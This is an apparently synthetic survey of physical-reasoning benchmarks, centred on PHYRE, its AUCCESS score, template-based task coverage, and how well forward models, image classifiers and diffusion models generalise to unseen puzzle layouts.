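# Benchmark coverage and generalisation claims in physical reasoning

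## What do physics-puzzle benchmarks measure, and what would count as generalising?

A physical reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems for measuring how well a computer program can predict or control the way simple objects move, fall and collide. Some consist of questions about pictures or videos. Others are closer to games, such as PHYRE, an often reused collection of puzzles that researchers at Facebook published in 2019.

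In a simple PHYRE-style puzzle, a green ball and a blue ball hang some distance apart above a flat floor, in a square world seen from the side. Without intervention, gravity pulls them down and they come to rest without touching. The player must get the green ball to touch the blue one for at least three seconds, and can only place one red ball, of any size and anywhere there is room, before the simulation starts. A red ball that comes down on the outer side of the green one may push it along the floor until it rests against the blue one. A slightly different placement misses or pushes the green ball the wrong way. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) illustrates this with three similar placements on one PHYRE task, only one of which works.

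### The design of PHYRE

Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) made the simulated world of *PHYRE* as simple as they could while still requiring some reasoning about physics. It has four types of body (balls, bars, standing sticks and jars), some fixed and some free to move. All bodies are rigid, gravity is constant, and there is a little friction. Colour marks each body's role. Black bodies are fixed, grey ones move but have no part in the goal, and the goal is always for the green body to touch a blue or purple one for three seconds. The simulator is deterministic, so the same placement on the same task always has the same result.

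Each puzzle comes from a template, a hand-designed layout with a goal. A generator produces 100 tasks from each template by varying details such as the positions, sizes and angles of the bodies. There are two tiers of difficulty, each with 25 templates and so 2,500 tasks. In the one-ball tier, PHYRE-B, a move consists of three numbers, two for the ball's position and one for its radius, which also determines its mass. In the two-ball tier, PHYRE-2B, a move consists of six numbers, and a random move is much less likely to succeed. The designers limited the difficulty so that a program placing balls at random would need, on average, no more than 10,000 attempts per task with one ball and 100,000 with two.

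Bakhtin and colleagues required every task to have a solution that still works after a shift of half a pixel. They also aimed for no template to have a "master solution" that solves nearly all of its tasks. They concede that some sharing of solutions is almost unavoidable, because tasks from one template have the same design.

In PHYRE, a program first gets a set of training tasks. It can run the simulator on them any number of times but isn't given the solutions. It then gets up to 100 attempts at each test task. After each attempt, it receives a yes or no for whether the task was solved, along with images of what happened. If the attempt failed, the scene resets to its starting position.

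### AUCCESS, the PHYRE score

Because anyone can solve a puzzle eventually by scattering balls about, the score has to take account of how many attempts a program needed. Bakhtin and colleagues use a measure they call AUCCESS, which runs from 0 to 100. Let s_k be the percentage of test tasks that the program has solved after at most k attempts. Then

AUCCESS = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k, where w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k) and k runs from 1 to 100.

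The weights shrink as k grows, so early success counts for more. Each term cancels part of the next, so the 100 weights sum to log 101, or about 4.615 in natural logarithms. If a program solves every task on exactly attempt m, then s_k is 0 before attempt m and 100 from there on, and the formula reduces to 100 × (1 − log m / log 101). Solving everything on the first attempt therefore scores 100. Solving everything on the second scores about 85, because the program misses the first weight, which is log 2, or 0.693 of the 4.615 total. Solving everything on the tenth scores about 50. The first attempt carries roughly as much weight as attempts 51 to 100 together.

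AUCCESS by itself does not distinguish a program that cannot solve some tasks from one that needs more attempts. A program that solves half of the tasks on its first try and never solves the rest scores 50, as does one that solves every task on its tenth try.

### Task distribution and coverage

An AUCCESS value applies to a particular set of test tasks, so it matters where those tasks came from. A benchmark's task distribution is the range of tasks its training and test items come from, together with how often each kind occurs. PHYRE's one-ball tier has a simple distribution of 25 equally common layouts, each with some variation in where its parts are placed.

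Coverage means how much of the range of situations in a claim is represented by a set of tasks, so it depends on the claim as much as on the tasks. PHYRE's 2,500 one-ball tasks cover "one-ball puzzles built on these 25 layouts" very well, "how rigid objects fall and collide" thinly, and "how the everyday physical world behaves" hardly at all. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) compared PHYRE with five other simulated environments and marked jointed bodies, ropes and springs, and leverage as missing from PHYRE or at most marginal. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) note in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* that nothing in PHYRE can break, and that its objects do not come in materials of different density, bounciness and friction.

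No benchmark can fully cover a broad claim. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that any benchmark holds one specific distribution of problems, that real problems in the same field may be harder or easier, and that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task people might use it for. Designers can still choose their sample well, but they seldom choose it at random. Of the language-model benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling from a defined space of tasks, while 55.2% relied at least partly on picking items deliberately.

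In PHYRE, variation within a template resembles a random draw, but the 25 templates in each tier are the ones its designers thought of, not a random sample. Each tier has 2,500 data points for measuring generalisation to new tasks on old layouts, but only 25 for measuring generalisation to new layouts.

### Levels of generalisation

Generalising means succeeding on cases that were absent from training. The significance of that success depends on how the new cases differ from the training cases, and researchers distinguish several levels of generalisation.

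The mildest test of generalisation uses new tasks from known templates, as PHYRE's within-template test does. In the version that *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (2022) describes, a program trains on 80% of the tasks in every template and is tested on the remaining 20%. The test tasks are new to the program, but it has trained on 80 similar tasks from each template. Statisticians call such test cases in-distribution because they come from the same task distribution as the training cases.

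Models can also be tested on new combinations of known elements. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this with PHYRE's simulator in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. They trained models on up to 60 of these and held out 10. A model that does well on those 10 shows combinatorial generalisation, because it has seen each type of object before but not those four together.

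PHYRE's cross-template test is harder to classify. A program trains on all the tasks from 20 templates and is then tested on the other five, whose layouts it has never seen. A new template looks like a new combination because it uses the same balls, bars and jars, but it may also require a trick that no training puzzle needed. Xue and colleagues object to the test for this reason. They argue that a low score may reflect an unlucky split rather than poor reasoning if the necessary physical rule never came up in training. Their own benchmark, Phy-Q, uses a clone of Angry Birds and groups 75 templates into 15 scenarios. Each scenario has one rule that solves all its templates, such as rolling a round object along a surface into the target, so a program can practise the rule on some templates and apply it to others. They call success on those other templates broad generalisation, and success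 on new tasks from a familiar template local generalisation.

The objection is fair. It makes a low cross-template score hard to interpret, though a high score is still just as impressive. Phy-Q's alternative also depends on a human judgement about which layouts share a rule.

Finally, a test may use physical quantities outside the range seen in training. Kang and colleagues trained models on videos of balls whose sizes and speeds fell within set limits, then tested them on balls beyond those limits. This is the simplest form of out-of-distribution testing, which means testing on cases from a different distribution than the training data. The same law of motion holds at higher speeds, so a model that had learned the law should still get the motion right.

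*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates the levels of generalisation with a numerical example. A program trains in worlds where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is within the training conditions. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, and one with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is outside the training range. The survey roughly ranks the kinds of generalisation from easiest to hardest: values between familiar ones, unseen combinations, values beyond the range, and entirely new categories that have no natural order. PHYRE's templates have no natural order either, so a novel template probably belongs near the hard end. The neural networks in the original PHYRE experiments did score far lower on the cross-template test than on the within-template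 test.

### Other kinds of physical reasoning benchmark

PHYRE requires a program to act, but most benchmarks in the field do not. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 of them and found that the program can intervene in five and only observe in the other eleven. Some benchmarks test prediction, such as ShapeStacks, in which a program looks at a stack of objects and predicts whether it will fall. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) is a more elaborate version in which a model sees still pictures of ramps, seesaws and rows of dominoes and must predict whom the chain reaction will hit. Other benchmarks test whether a program can judge if a video is physically possible. IntPhys, for instance, has clips in which an object vanishes behind a screen, and *PhysMRV* (2026) lists more recent successors such as IntPhys 2 and ImplausiBench. In CLEVRER, a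 program watches short videos of collisions and answers questions about what happened, why, what comes next, and what would have happened otherwise. The newest benchmarks test models that generate video by judging the physics of the clips they produce. *PhyGround* (2026) scores such models separately on 13 physical laws.

These formats are not interchangeable, even when the physics is the same. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tests centre of mass, levers and Newton's first law through both multiple-choice questions about images and generated video, and needs quite different measures for the two. In *PhysVista* (2026), vision-language models (which take in images and text and reply in text) did better at perceiving the state of a scene than at working out its dynamics. Puzzles that require action also test aim, so when a player fails one, it can be hard to tell whether the reasoning was wrong or the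 shot was imprecise, as Xue and colleagues point out.

Even "tested on PHYRE" can mean more than one thing. Xu and colleagues reused its puzzles for vision-language models, but these models are poor at naming exact coordinates, so the researchers laid a five-by-five grid over the scene and offered five ball sizes. The models had 125 possible moves and ten attempts. The trained networks in the original experiments ranked 10,000 candidate placements and had 100 attempts. Although the puzzles are the same, a success rate from the first set-up and an AUCCESS value from the second are results from rather different tests.

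### From a score to a claim

People usually use benchmarks to make a generalisation claim, a statement that a model's success extends to cases beyond those tested. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score can support such a claim only with added assumptions, and that broader claims need more of them.

The narrowest generalisation claim is that the model would do about as well on further cases from the same distribution. This claim is justified if the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. PHYRE's within-template test comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. A claim that the model would do equally well on other benchmarks requires evidence that its performance holds up when the problems and the data change. A claim about a general ability, such as "physical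 reasoning", also requires an argument that the benchmark's problems represent that ability.

Researchers can also narrow a claim to fit the evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores were therefore a good guide to which model would do better on new images, but not to how well it would do.

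Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why more test items of the same sort do not settle a broad claim. Any set of observations fits several descriptions that agree on everything seen so far and disagree about the next case. Suppose a program gets a high within-template score on PHYRE. It may have learned how balls, bars and jars push one another around, or it may have learned, for each of 25 layouts, roughly where the red ball tends to work. The second would be a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the benchmark but fails once the situation changes in ways that should not matter. Both descriptions predict success on task 101 from a familiar template, and on task 1,001. They predict different results on a new template, so the evidence has to come from new templates. Kang and colleagues reason in the same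 way about video models. Because we cannot look up what law a model has learned, we have to infer it from the model's predictions in unfamiliar scenes.

A low score calls for the same caution, because a program may fail through poor aim or visual perception, which have little to do with physics. For high and low scores alike, the question is what we can conclude about untested cases from a score on a particular set of physics problems.

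## How well do models solve PHYRE puzzles of a kind they have not trained on?

Most models trained on PHYRE score about half as high on unfamiliar templates as on new tasks from familiar ones. Bakhtin and colleagues reported this gap when they published the benchmark in 2019. Later methods have raised both scores without closing the gap.

### The 2019 baselines

Bakhtin and colleagues tested five programs, or agents. The simplest picks placements at random and does no training. In the one-ball tier, it scored 13.7 on the within-template test and 13.0 on the cross-template test. Because these scores are so close, if the other agents do worse on new templates, it isn't because those tasks are harder to solve by chance.

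The other agents rank candidate placements for each task and try them in order. One, a memory agent, ignores the scene. During training it runs the candidates through the simulator and ranks them by the share of training tasks they solve. It scored 18.5 on new templates, so some placements are slightly more likely to work than others whatever the layout. On familiar templates, the researchers told it each task's template and let it keep a separate ranking for each template, yet it scored only 2.4. That is worse than chance, which is odd for an agent with more information. This is possibly because its top choices are so close together that when one fails, the rest do too. Bakhtin and colleagues did notice a lack of variety in their agents' rankings. If the 2.4 is right, a fixed list of placements for each template is not enough to do well even on familiar templates.

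The strongest baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how good a move is. A PHYRE player makes only one move, so the DQN estimates how likely a placement of the red ball is to solve the task. It does not predict how anything will move. An image-recognition network processes the starting scene, a smaller network processes the three numbers that describe the ball, and a final stage combines their outputs into a probability of success. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the DQN on the outcomes of 100,000 random placements per training task.

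The DQN scored 77.6 on tasks from familiar templates and 36.8 on tasks from new ones. A program that solved every task on its third attempt would score about 76, and one that always needed 18 attempts would score about 37. Within ten attempts, the DQN solved 81.4% of the tasks from familiar templates and 34.5% of those from new ones. With two balls to place, it scored 67.8 on familiar templates and 23.2 on new ones, while random placement scored about 3.

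Another version of the DQN keeps learning during the test. After each task, solved or not, it trains on its attempts before starting the next. This raised the cross-template score from 36.8 to 56.2 with one ball and from 23.2 to 39.6 with two. However, the test includes 100 tasks from each new template, so by the later tasks the agent has already practised on those layouts. It also learns from up to 100 attempts at every task, even when the score counts only tasks solved in fewer, because this saved computing time. The 56.2 is therefore good evidence that the network can learn a new layout from practice, but weak evidence that it carries knowledge over from the old ones.

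Bakhtin and colleagues, who designed the cross-template test, reported within-template and cross-template scores side by side and acknowledged that their baselines showed "limited generalization abilities". A conference reviewer of their paper found the cross-template results hard to interpret without a description of the physics that each template tests. Xue and colleagues later made a similar complaint.

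### Forward models

Two of the three reviewers also asked for agents that predict what will happen, and Bakhtin and colleagues recommended the same for future work. Such an agent needs a forward model, which predicts later states of a scene from earlier ones. Objects obey the same physical laws in every template, so an agent with a good enough forward model could work out the result of a placement on a layout it had never seen.

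*Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) tested whether predicting how a scene will unfold helps a system solve PHYRE puzzles. For each candidate placement, a forward model predicted the scene second by second, and a classifier used the starting and predicted scenes to estimate whether the placement would succeed. The researchers ran their best system with and without ten seconds of prediction. Within templates, prediction raised the score from 76.7 to 80.0. Across templates, it did not improve the score, which was 40.7 without prediction and 40.3 with it. The researchers concluded that the gains were "contingent on the test tasks being small variations of train tasks".

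The within-template gain disappeared when the researchers stopped training the system to predict accurately but left the rest of it unchanged, so the gain did not come from the larger network. It was largest on templates with many objects, where a single look at the scene presumably reveals less. Even on familiar templates, the benefit levelled off after about five seconds of prediction. On new templates, the predicted motion looked realistic but was too inaccurate to distinguish a placement that works from one that narrowly fails.

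More accurate prediction did not always lead to better scores. Forward models that tracked each object separately predicted motion more accurately than those that generated whole images, but the highest-scoring model was a whole-image one. The researchers suggest that contact between two bodies is easier to detect in an image than in a list of positions and sizes. They could also train an image-based forward model and its classifier together.

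*Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RPIN, a system that tracks objects while taking their surroundings into account. RPIN processes the whole image before cutting out the region around each object, so the description of a ball includes the wall next to it. It then computes how each object affects every other and predicts where they will all be at the next step. A classifier uses these predictions to score the placement. RPIN scored 85.2 within templates, about eight points above the DQN, and 42.2 across templates, about five points above it.

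RPIN's cross-template score of 42.2 is an average over PHYRE's ten official splits, each of which has its own five test templates. Other papers give the score as 50.86, which is RPIN's result on split 0 alone, listed in an appendix by Qi and colleagues. The templates in that split are easier than most, since the DQN also does better on them (43.69, against its average of 36.8). Any difference between a ten-split average and a split 0 score therefore partly reflects the different test templates.

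RPIN's predictions of motion worsened less on new templates than its puzzle scores did. Over the same number of steps, the average squared error in predicted positions was about one and a half times as large as on familiar templates. On the same split, the puzzle score fell from 85 to 51. Half a ball's width can decide the outcome of a puzzle, so a modest loss of accuracy can lower the score a lot.

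Ahmed, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a network about motion without making it predict whole scenes. Their network estimates whether a placement will succeed, as the DQN does, but during training it also has to judge how similarly two attempts would unfold. The researchers measured similarity either by the distance between the objects' paths or with a measure that the network learned from the images. The method scored 86.2 within templates and 41.9 across them. (The paper catalogue HyperAI gives 39.9 for the latter, which would not change the comparison much.)

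Ahmed and colleagues also tested their method on the two-ball tier, which few others have attempted, and the contrast is starker there. The method scored 77.6 within templates, almost ten points above the DQN, and 24.3 across templates, about one point above it. The network's gain from learning about motion was almost entirely limited to the layouts it had trained on.

### An image classifier that predicts no motion

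All these methods assume that learning about motion helps to solve the puzzles. *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* challenged that assumption in 2022. The researchers used a vision transformer (ViT), a standard image-recognition network already trained on other pictures. They trained it to classify pictures of the starting scene, with the red ball in place, as successes or failures. The network received no information about what happened between the start and the outcome.

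On puzzles from templates not seen in training, the ViT scored 56.31 and RPIN scored 50.86. On templates seen in training, the ViT scored 84.16 and RPIN 85.49. Two other image classifiers scored about the same as the ViT, with 54 to 55 on unseen templates and roughly 84 on seen ones. The researchers reasonably called the result surprising, because RPIN was also given each object's outline and true path during training.

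The RPIN scores in this comparison come from split 0. The ViT's probably do too, because the researchers report a spread of only about two points, whereas cross-template scores usually vary by seven to ten points between splits. If so, the ViT leads by about five points on a single set of five templates. In their survey, Melnik and colleagues compare the ViT's 56 with RPIN's ten-split average of 42 and describe RPIN as "quite far behind", which makes the lead look more than twice as large. Some of the ViT's lead may also come from pre-training on other images.

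Even so, the result weakens the case for forward models, at least as they stood in 2022. The ViT, which had only learned to label still pictures, matched the best of them on familiar templates and did no worse on new ones. Its predictions of where the red ball would work, when mapped, resembled maps of where the ball actually works. The researchers suggest that the ViT had picked up general knowledge, for example that the ball should start near something that can move. That could be physical common sense or a rule of thumb that happens to work in PHYRE.

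### What the true frames prove

Forward models might fail to help because knowing the motion helps little, or because their predictions are poor. To test this, the same researchers gave a video classifier frames taken directly from PHYRE's simulator, one second apart. With only the starting frame, the classifier scored 73.53 within templates and 46.02 across them. With four frames it scored 86.75 and 73.81, and with eight it reached about 95 on both. The researchers treat this as the ceiling for forward models and conclude that knowing the motion does help.

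The eight-frame result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frames can show the puzzle being solved. Eight frames cover seven seconds, and success requires only three seconds of contact. The simulator stops as soon as a task is solved, and when a run ended early, the researchers filled the remaining places with copies of its last frame. So whenever a placement succeeds within seven seconds, the input ends with one or more frames of the green body touching its target. A classifier only has to recognise contact to label that input correctly. It might not even need to do that, since repeated frames could indicate that the run ended early.

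The four-frame result is more informative because the frames stop three seconds in, when almost no placement can have succeeded yet, so the classifier had to predict how the run would end. On new templates, it still scored almost 28 points higher with these frames than with the starting frame alone. Some of that gain may come from runs in which the green body had already reached its target and only had to stay there, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from predicting the outcome.

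The experiment does show that forward models lose points because they predict motion poorly, not because they fail to recognise a solved puzzle. Given correct frames, the classifier judged success almost as well on new templates as on familiar ones. In a similar test in *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*, the best classifiers worked almost perfectly on familiar templates once the simulator supplied about ten seconds of true motion.

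A further experiment in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* supports this. The researchers replaced the three true frames after the starting frame with frames from a video-prediction network. When they trained this network and the classifier together, the system scored 75.22 and 46.42, barely more than the classifier scored with the starting frame alone. When they trained the prediction network separately first, its frames became more accurate, but the puzzle scores dropped to 64.90 and 44.33. The separately trained network's error was also seven times as large on new templates as on those it had trained on.

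Scores obtained with true frames do not count as solutions to PHYRE. An agent that used true frames would have to run the simulator before making its attempt, which Bakhtin and colleagues regard as against the spirit of the benchmark.

### Did later papers overstate their results?

A model that scores 85 within the templates it trained on may score only 42 on new ones, so the within-template score alone can make a model look close to mastery. Researchers have mostly reported both scores. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*, Qi and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues and *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* all do so.

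Melnik and colleagues list nine follow-up methods up to 2023 and name one, SlotFormer (Wu and colleagues, 2022), that was not tested across templates. A rival team, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), later ran SlotFormer on new templates in *Neural Force Field* and got a score of 21.04, not far above random placement. They trained it on far less data than RPIN had, so the score may understate its ability. Even so, the result shows how uncertain performance on new templates can remain when only a within-template score is reported.

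Overstatement more often comes from generous wording or a convenient comparison. Qi and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach generalises well to novel environments. This is true compared with earlier methods, because its error in predicting motion on new templates was less than a fifth of the best alternative's. But a reader of the abstract would not guess that the puzzle score drops by half.

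Melnik and colleagues point out that most later papers compare their models with the plain DQN and leave out the version that learns during the test. They call the plain version "slightly worse", but across templates it is 19 points worse. The plain DQN is the fairer comparison for a model that does not learn during the test, but using it alone obscures the fact that, averaged over ten splits, neither RPIN nor the best system in *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* came near the 56.2 that the omitted version reached in 2019 by practising on the new templates.

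### Results since 2023

Some researchers have moved on to successors to PHYRE, such as *I-PHYRE* (2023), in which the player removes blocks at chosen moments to make balls drop into an abyss. Agents trained on ten basic games did nearly as well on ten similar games with shifted positions and angles, but worse on games that added noise, combined elements in new ways or had several balls. The researchers concluded that generalising to similar games was no longer the interesting problem, and built their main evaluation around entirely new games.

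Researchers have continued to train new models on PHYRE, though slowly. Li and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the ViT study, returned to forward models. Their network estimates the force on each object, rather than predicting positions directly, by adding up the contributions of whatever is touching or attracting it. A standard numerical method then uses Newton's second law to turn the forces into motion. The network was trained on 12,000 simulated attempts, compared with 3.2 million for RPIN and 200 million for the DQN, and scored 49.22 on the cross-template test.

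That looks lower than the ViT's 56.31, but the two numbers probably come from different splits. The scores that Li and colleagues give for RPIN and the DQN match those models' results on split 1, a harder one than most. The cross-template scores only make sense when they are lined up by split:

| Model | Average of ten splits | Split 0 | Split 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement (Bakhtin and colleagues) | 13.0 | 11.78 | 12.42 |
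| DQN (Bakhtin and colleagues) | 36.8 | 43.69 | 30.96 |
| RPIN (Qi and colleagues) | 42.2 | 50.86 | 36.58 |
| ViT (*On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*) | – | 56.31 | – |
| Neural Force Field (Li and colleagues) | – | – | 49.22 |

On the same five templates, the force-based model beats RPIN by almost 13 points, more than twice the ViT's lead over RPIN on split 0. This is the best evidence so far that a forward model can help on new templates, although it comes from only one split. Li and colleagues built in the step from force to motion and supplied the objects' outlines, so the network only had to learn which forces arise. Building in Newton's second law is reasonable because it holds well beyond PHYRE, but it means that a high score partly reflects what the designers knew.

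Competition on the benchmark has slowed. RPIN still leads Wizwand's leaderboard *Physical Reasoning on PHYRE-1B cross-template (test)* with 42.2, and every entry dates from 2021. The leaderboard omits the ViT, the force-based model and the DQN that learns during the test, all of which have scored higher. All of these models are fairly small networks trained on PHYRE itself, and their scores don't show what a large general-purpose model could do. Every template counts as new for a model that has never trained on the puzzles, and Xu and colleagues pooled the 1,000 tasks from both test sets when they tried vision-language models on PHYRE.

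## How can a model score well without learning how objects interact?

A model can do well on familiar PHYRE templates without learning how objects interact. Trained models lose about half their score on new templates, although the physics is the same. One explanation is that they learn how the training layouts behave instead. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2019 that all the tasks share one underlying causal model, physics, and suggested trying methods designed to find what stays constant across situations.

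### Two rules that fit the same data

Objects in PHYRE affect one another only when they touch. Between contacts, a ball moves under gravity alone. To work out what it will do in the next instant, one needs its own state (position, velocity, rotation and size) and the states of whatever it is touching. A bar on the far side of the scene makes no difference until something reaches it. The true rule is therefore local:

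change in motion of object i = g(state of i, states of the objects touching i)

A neural network that receives the whole scene can also learn a rule of a more general form:

change in motion of object i = h(states of all the objects in the scene)

The local rule is the special case of h that ignores everything out of reach. Many other versions of h also depend on distant objects, and some fit the training data just as closely.

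In a hypothetical template, a green ball always drops onto a bar that slopes down to the right, and a jar always stands at the lower left. The ball rolls right in every training task. A network could learn that balls roll down slopes, or that the green ball ends up on the right whenever there is a jar at the lower left. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error on the training tasks, and both rules give the same error. A within-template test can't show which rule the network learned, because its tasks also have a jar at the lower left. The two rules predict different outcomes only when the jar moves or the bar slopes the other way.

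According to Bakhtin and colleagues, tasks from one template share a general strategy, but each needs its own solution. To succeed, a layout rule of this kind therefore has to adjust the placement of the red ball to each task rather than recall memorised answers. It can do that by interpolating between the training tasks, which are close together.

The design of many PHYRE agents also favours layout rules, because these agents predict the result directly from the starting picture, as the image classifiers in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* did. The local rule gives only the next instant, so an agent has to apply it many times to find out how a run ends.

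### A worked example with invented numbers

An invented example illustrates how much of the possible range a few templates might cover. Suppose the world is a square with sides of length 1, and each scene contains two objects. The second object's offset from the first consists of two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical. Each number lies between −1 and 1, so the possible offsets form a square of area 4.

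Suppose there are 25 templates, and each lets the offset vary within a patch of 0.1 by 0.1. Each patch has an area of 0.01, so together they cover at most 0.25, or 6.25% of the square, and less if they overlap. Generating 10,000 tasks per template instead of 100 would fill the same patches more densely without adding new ones.

With three objects, a layout has two independent offsets, and the space of layouts has a volume of 4 × 4 = 16. Each template covers a volume of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 25 templates cover at most 0.0025, or about 0.016% of the space. Each additional object divides the covered share by 400, so with four objects it is about 0.00004%.

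Scenes with more objects cover a smaller share of all layouts, but they provide more examples of pairs, because three objects form three pairs and four form six. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model learns a rule about pairs of objects or one about whole layouts.

The example understates coverage in PHYRE because it counts only starting positions. Objects move during a run and meet in places where they did not start, and an agent can place the red ball almost anywhere. However, arrangements of the template's own bodies are still sparsely covered.

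### A diffusion model trained on PHYRE

Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2025) encountered this sparseness while building a new kind of motion model in *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible result remains. This one generates the paths of every moving object over 64 time steps, all at once. A forward model can only work onwards from a starting state, but this model also accepts conditions on later states. Given where the green ball must start and finish, it can fill in the paths and find a starting position for the red ball.

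The model is object-centred, meaning it represents each object separately and processes them all with the same network layers. One layer calculates how each object influences every other at a given time step, and another relates an object's states over time. The order of the objects makes no difference, and the model treats an event the same way whenever it occurs in the run. Its design does not ensure that it treats an event the same way wherever it occurs in the scene.

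Lange and colleagues changed the usual PHYRE setup. They gave the model the exact features of the objects instead of images, and measured the error in its predicted paths instead of AUCCESS.

The researchers found that PHYRE's tasks cover only a few starting locations for most objects. To compensate, they shifted each training scene by a random distance, up to its full width left or right and likewise up or down. Objects in PHYRE bounce off the edges of the world, which have no visible walls, so in a shifted scene they would seem to bounce off empty space. The researchers therefore enclosed each scene with fixed bars. They report that these changes were "necessary for any generalization beyond the limited training trajectories", but give no figures for a model trained without them.

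Shifting a scene moves everything in it by the same amount, so a ball just to the left of a bar stays just to the left of it. The shifts therefore taught the model that absolute position does not matter, but added no new relative positions. In the worked example, they would leave the covered share at 6.25%.

Lange and colleagues first trained the model on a single template with three moving balls. The median error was 0.034 in a scene 1 unit wide, but the mean was 0.153 because a large group of predictions, mostly for runs with more collisions, were badly wrong. When they trained one model on all 25 templates, its errors differed widely between templates and again tended to be larger in those with more collisions. They had expected the model to apply what it learned about collisions in one template to the others, because there are few types of object and collisions are local in space and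 time. They took the uneven errors as a sign that it did so only to a limited extent.

The uneven errors are fairly weak evidence that the model did not learn how objects interact. Small mistakes grow with every collision, so even a model that had learned a good local rule would do worse on templates with many collisions. The test tasks also came from templates used in training, so the experiment did not measure transfer to new layouts.

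They also built a version of the model that treats the whole scene as one long list of numbers, with no separate objects. On the three-ball template, its median error was 0.035, compared with 0.034 for the full model, and its mean error was 0.166, compared with 0.153. As long as the layout stays the same, a model seems to lose little by not distinguishing objects.

The model also failed in ways that a good physical rule would not. Its paths quickly became implausible when, for example, the red ball was much larger or smaller than in the training runs for that task. When runs were longer or shorter than the 64 steps used in training, objects sometimes passed through each other or began to fall upwards. The researchers believe the model had learned to handle the beginning and end of a run specifically for that length.

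Lange and colleagues suspect that the model uses every object's position relative to all the others. PHYRE contains few such arrangements, so the model can associate a collision with the task in which it happened instead of with the objects that collided. The diffusion method may contribute to this, because the paths are mostly noise at the start and the model cannot yet predict which objects will meet, so it has to include them all. The researchers present limited coverage as a likely cause but say they could not test its effect, because they knew of no benchmark that had much more varied arrangements and gave access to the objects' features.

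### Shortcut learning

The same pattern occurs outside physics. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" shows how this can happen with a small experiment. A simple network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow this pattern. When stars and moons can appear anywhere, its accuracy drops to that of random guessing, because it learned the locations rather than the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller.

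Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model can learn by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training examples, as would be the case if a model memorised each PHYRE training task. Shortcuts also pass in-distribution tests, but only the intended rule passes out-of-distribution tests as well.

In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A PHYRE agent that relies on recognising the template would be doing much the same thing.

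A network may learn a shortcut even when the intended rule fits the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues explain this by arguing that networks learn whichever solution is easiest for them, which depends on the architecture, training data, loss function and training method. Standard training favours simple functions, and a common loss function does little to drive further learning once a network has a simple rule that works. This account is reasonable, but it explains failures better than it predicts them. Except in simple cases, nobody can say in advance how easy a given rule will be for a given network. The account also leaves open how much variety the training data would need.

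### When partial coverage is enough

Some researchers have worked out exact conditions under which a model can succeed on combinations it has never seen. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study data that a process builds out of separate components. Their example is a picture of two simple shapes, called sprites, one of which may partly cover the other. Let z_k stand for the properties of component k, such as its position, size and colour. The process is

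f(z) = C(φ_1(z_1), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each function φ_k draws one sprite on its own, and C combines the drawings into the final picture. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model which matches f everywhere on P also matches it everywhere on Q if it uses the same C and the same division into components, and if four conditions hold:

- **Smoothness.** The functions involved are differentiable, and C does not change arbitrarily fast.
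- **Compositional support.** For every k, supp P_{z_k} = supp Q_{z_k}. Each component takes the same range of values in training as in the test, though not necessarily in the same combinations.
- **Sufficient support.** For every value of z_k, there is a finite set of training points p with that value for which rank Σ_p ∂C/∂φ_k(φ(p)) = M, where M is the number of values in the component's drawing. In the sprite example, every pixel of a sprite has to be visible in at least one training picture. If another sprite always covers part of it, the model cannot learn what that part looks like.
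- **A starting point.** There is at least one training point where the model's components agree with the true ones.

The conditions can be met even when training covers very few of the possible combinations. In one experiment, one sprite could vary freely while the other was limited to one or two fixed settings, so nearly all combinations were missing from training. The table gives the R² score for reconstructed pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

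| Network and training data (Wiedemer and colleagues) | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, one sprite varies at a time | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Compositional network, same data | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Compositional network, some sprite positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |

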